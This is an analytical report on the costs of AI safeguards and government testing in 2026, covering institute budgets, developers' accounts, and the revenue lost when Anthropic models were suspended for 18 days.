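### Government budgets

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the American centre for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ABC News reported that this is about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's, so Britain spends some 60 times as much relative to national income.

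CAISI's annual budget of $10 million would pay for 20 specialists at the $500,000 a head assumed earlier for developers, with nothing left for computers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million, or about $184 million a day, according to the amended share prospectus cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, Anthropic took in CAISI's annual budget about every 80 minutes. The US government also spends far more on promoting AI than on testing it. In July it pledged $5 billion, 500 times CAISI's annual budget, to boost AI in scientific research, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026).

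The two institutes' budgets leave out most of the agencies that take part. The NSA, which leads the classified hacking tests, has a secret budget. Nuclear experts at the NNSA and staff at CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre work on AI as part of much larger jobs, and their time is counted under those jobs. Developers also pay for some of the government's testing. Anthropic, for example, promised in June to supply computing power for it. But some of the institutes' money goes to work that has little to do with cooperation, such as assessing Chinese models that anyone can download.

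Legislators have had trouble deciding what the American centre needs. On June 25, 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to put the centre into law with up to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money separately. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal. He said it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", Roll Call reported. He also proposed lifting a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew that too because he didn't know the right number.

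The bill's sponsor thought the centre needed five times the $20 million the bill offered, which is the clearest sign of an underestimate in the public record. But the $20 million may have been the figure least likely to cause a fight, rather than an estimate of need. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but warned against settling the matter in a way that would "undermine future progress on the bill".

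### What the companies' accounts contain

Anthropic's investors have a particular reason to ask what safeguards cost. Its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. An investor could reasonably want to know how much profit the company gives up for that purpose. Press coverage of the prospectus seems to include no separate figure for safeguards or security, although the filing is roughly 300 pages long and could contain one in a note that reporters did not mention.

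Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published the main figures from OpenAI's leaked, audited 2025 accounts, which the Financial Times verified. Fortune's Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, found them hard to interpret. The accounts divide OpenAI's spending into four broad categories, none of them for safeguards. The right-hand column of the table below is an inference from how companies normally classify such expenses.

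| Category | OpenAI's spending in 2025 | Security work it probably includes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $7.5 billion | Computing for classifiers on live traffic, and staff who review flagged accounts |
| Research and development | $19.18 billion | Training classifiers, red-teaming, and preparing special versions for government testers |
| Sales and marketing | $5.73 billion | Some of the staff who help agencies use the models |
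| General and administrative | $1.57 billion | Lawyers, background checks, building security and talks with officials |

Even a large security expense is hard to see in categories of this size. OpenAI's review of its agents' activity reportedly costs 500,000 a day. If that figure is in US dollars and the review continued for a year, it would cost about $180 million, just under 1% of the company's research and development spending in 2025. The cost of a secure data centre would be even harder to identify, because a company that builds one records it as an asset and spreads the cost over many years, together with the chips, the power supply and everything else in the building.

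Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and that total probably includes the cost of its classifiers. One percent of it would be about $89 million and 5% about $447 million. Both sums probably overstate what the classifiers would cost at those percentages, because the total likely includes training new models, and the published percentages apply only to running finished ones.

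A shortage of computers has the opposite effect, causing a percentage based on average costs to understate the expense of classifiers. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its long contracts. When a company is buying extra capacity at those prices, the additional computing its classifiers need costs more than the average.

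### The price of a delay

A simple formula gives a developer's loss when a model is late or unavailable:

loss = daily revenue × number of days × share of that revenue lost for good

The last term is difficult to estimate because it depends on how customers respond to the delay. If a customer waits for the model and then buys everything it had planned to, the developer loses almost nothing. If the customer signs a contract with a competitor instead, the developer loses those sales and perhaps several years of later ones.

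The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 full days, from June 13 to 30. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $11,555 million, or about $127 million a day, according to Rijo. At that rate, 18 days of revenue across all its products came to about $2.3 billion, and the company would have lost about $230 million for every 10% of that it never recovered. Sales were growing so quickly that a day in June probably brought in more than the quarter's average. At the third quarter's daily rate, 18 days of revenue would have been $3.3 billion, and each 10% about $330 million.

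Nobody outside Anthropic knows the true share, and the company may not know it either, but it was probably well below 10%. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers are likely to have depended on it, and customers could still pay for Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models. Anthropic could also use the computers that would have run Fable 5 for other work.

The suspension could still have cost Anthropic a lot if it drove away a few of its biggest customers. By the end of September, about 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million with Anthropic over the previous twelve months. If 23 customers of that size left for a year, Anthropic would lose at least $230 million in revenue, equal to 10% of its revenue for the 18 days and about 24% of the $974 million operating profit it made in the second quarter.

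Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, quoted the cloud analyst David Linthicum, who feared this kind of lasting damage. Linthicum expected a "chilling effect" on research, in which OpenAI would hesitate over its next release for fear of losing billions in revenue. He also thought foreign customers might switch to domestic suppliers. The suspension itself seems unlikely to have cost billions. To lose even $2 billion in 18 days, Anthropic would have had to lose nearly all its sales, including those of the models it never switched off. The total could reach billions if customers left for years, but Linthicum noted that Europe had no real alternative of its own.

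Anthropic's later results don't settle the question. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and by only 47% in the third. The suspension may have contributed to the slowdown, and each percentage point of growth was worth about $116 million in the third quarter alone. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown mainly to other causes: customers disliked some of Anthropic's models, OpenAI had a strong new one, and some people think demand for AI drops in the summer. He also mentioned the 30-day storage of Fable customers' traffic. If he is right, this safeguard may have lost Anthropic a good deal in sales, even though the storage itself costs very little.

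OpenAI's 13-day limited preview of GPT-5.6 is a more typical example of delay, because OpenAI agreed to it. The company's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion was about $36 million a day, or $465 million over 13 days, so every 10% of that revenue lost permanently would have cost about $47 million. OpenAI was earning more by mid-2026, which would raise the figure. But it kept selling its older models throughout, so only the extra sales GPT-5.6 would have brought in were at risk. The company also spent some of the time changing the model, which it might have had to do anyway.

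None of these sums include the loss to people who wanted to use a model for defence. During the suspension, dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the disputed ability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, argued that taking such models away from attackers also takes them from defenders. If the suspension caused a hospital's software supplier to find a flaw 18 days late, and criminals exploited it in the meantime, the hospital would bear the loss and probably never learn that the suspension had contributed to it.

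### Do people underestimate the cost?

To show that people underestimate a cost, a researcher would have to compare their estimates with the true figure. For AI safeguards, nobody outside the companies and agencies could supply that figure. Polls on AI often measure something else. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from CNAS, an American national security think tank, cites a poll in which 57% of Americans thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. That poll measures how worried people are, not what they think safeguards cost. The House committee's debate over CAISSI's budget didn't cover what developers spend. It is more useful to check whether each of the usual explanations for an underestimate would make the cost look too small.

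Delay is probably the most underestimated cost, because a company's accounts don't record the sales it missed. Anthropic reported 144% growth and a healthy operating profit for the quarter in which its best product was suspended for 18 days. Someone who saw only the accounts wouldn't know that the suspension had happened. Customers' wasted time is also easy to miss, because it doesn't appear in the developer's accounts and is spread so thinly across the customers' own that they are unlikely to measure it.

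Spreading the work over many teams also makes some costs hard to see, even for people with full access to the company's accounts. When Anthropic moved staff from other teams onto Fable 5's safeguards, its expenses may not have risen, but the work those people had been doing must have slowed or stopped. To calculate the full cost of safeguards, a finance department would have to estimate the value of unfinished projects.

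Secrecy is a weaker explanation. The NSA's spending and the terms of the government's review framework are not public, but people who don't know what the NSA spends could overestimate it just as easily. Someone who hears that the agency is running classified tests could imagine an enormous programme. Secrecy probably does lead people to underestimate companies' exposure to leaks, because a company has little reason to announce that an agency leaked its secrets, and the agency has even less.

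People don't hear about the harm that safeguards prevent, such as an attack stopped by a classifier, so they underestimate what safeguards achieve rather than what they cost. If anything, this makes the cost look too high for the benefit. It could still lead to too little spending, for example if legislators cut a testing centre's budget because nothing terrible had happened.

News coverage could lead people to underestimate or overestimate the cost of cooperation. Reporters wrote a great deal about the suspension and the Pentagon's blacklisting, while the public knows about OpenAI's weekly meetings with UK AISI mainly because OpenAI described them. A reader who follows only the disputes will miss the steady cost of routine work, and may also think that companies regularly lose their best product by cooperating with the government, when this has happened once. Only a study of the coverage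 and its readers could show which error is more common.

### Reasons to suspect exaggeration

Companies have an incentive to make their safeguards sound burdensome, because officials may respond with lighter rules or give them more credit for what they already do. This is a reason to be careful with figures such as the thousands of hours of testing behind Fable 5, which Anthropic published while defending itself against the government.

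The same company has a reason to understate its safety costs to investors. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" to sound like a normal business. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the audience, and a figure deserves more trust when it goes against the company's interest at the time. Amodei's statement in January that classifiers took close to 5% of running costs on some models is hard to judge by this test. He had a reason to choose a high figure, because he was arguing that the burden tempts competitors to drop their classifiers, but he was also admitting to an expense that investors might dislike.

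Safeguards can also bring in business. CNAS expects governments and large companies to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often can't judge a product's risks and don't bear all the harm. A developer that sells mainly to businesses can so recover some of what it spends on safeguards through sales. A single customer in Anthropic's largest group brings in more each year than Congress gives CAISI, so winning even a few such contracts would matter. But the benefit is far from certain. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic over contract terms after the company had worked with government testers for well over a year.

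Some costs are also falling, most clearly the cost of computing for classifiers, which fell within a year from 23.7% to about 1% of running costs for a narrow set of subjects. Total spending on safeguards may not fall, though, because more capable models have so far led Anthropic to guard more subjects. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI that dramatically speeds up progress. Meeting that definition would trigger extra safety rules inside the company, according to Rijo.

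The most important correction is to exclude spending that would happen anyway. Suppose a developer spends $300 million a year on classifiers and would have spent $280 million without any agreement with a government. Cooperation then costs it $20 million, and quoting the full $300 million overstates that cost fifteen times over. CNAS points out that safeguards are discretionary. Since the law doesn't require these classifiers, developers would probably pay for most of them without an agreement. The remaining costs are the time engineers spend with government testers, the repairs that only those testers prompted, and any delay beyond the developer's own schedule.

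### Beside total spending and possible harm

Computing for safeguards is a small part of a frontier developer's spending. OpenAI paid Microsoft $6.05 billion in 2025 under cost of revenue, according to Zitron, presumably in large part for the computers that answer customers' requests. At Anthropic's lowest published rate of 1%, classifiers would have cost OpenAI about $60 million of that, and at 5% about $300 million. OpenAI's peak figure of 16%, which covers many subjects besides weapons, would bring the cost to about $970 million if it applied all year. These amounts range from 0.2% to just under 3% of the company's total costs of $34 billion. The highest is about a sixth of what OpenAI spent on sales and marketing.

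Ordinary competition can cost a developer more. Nolan reported that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is more than 5% of the company's total computing and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year.

Protecting model weights from foreign states could raise the total considerably, because the cost grows with the number of secure buildings. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. If high security added a tenth to all of that spending, the rate assumed earlier for a single site, it would cost about $90 billion, far more than any plausible bill for classifiers. A developer would need that level of protection only where it keeps its most dangerous models, so the real sum should be much smaller.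 But the difference between $3 billion and $30 billion would still affect the total more than CAISI's budget or the cost of running a classifier.

Whether the money is well spent depends on the harm it prevents, which is even harder to measure than the cost. It is easier to calculate how much harm the safeguards would have to prevent to be worth their cost. Suppose developers and governments together spend $2 billion a year on them, and a biological attack would do $1 trillion of damage. The safeguards would then be worth their cost if they cut the chance of such an attack by 0.2 percentage points a year, say from 1% to 0.8%. If the worst they could prevent was a cyberattack costing $10 billion, they would have to stop one every five years. These amounts are all assumptions, but they show why someone who takes the biological danger seriously will accept almost any current estimate of the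 cost, while someone who doesn't may reasonably object to a few hundred million dollars.

Insurance could eventually supply a less arbitrary figure. CNAS wants policymakers to support a market for it, along with clearer liability for misuse and more disclosure by companies. If an insurer charged a developer $50 million a year less for having good classifiers, the discount would be an outside estimate of the harm those classifiers prevent, made by a company that loses money when it is wrong. But an insurer prices only the losses it has agreed to pay, so the discount would leave out much of the damage from the worst attacks. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophe involving AI might exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover.
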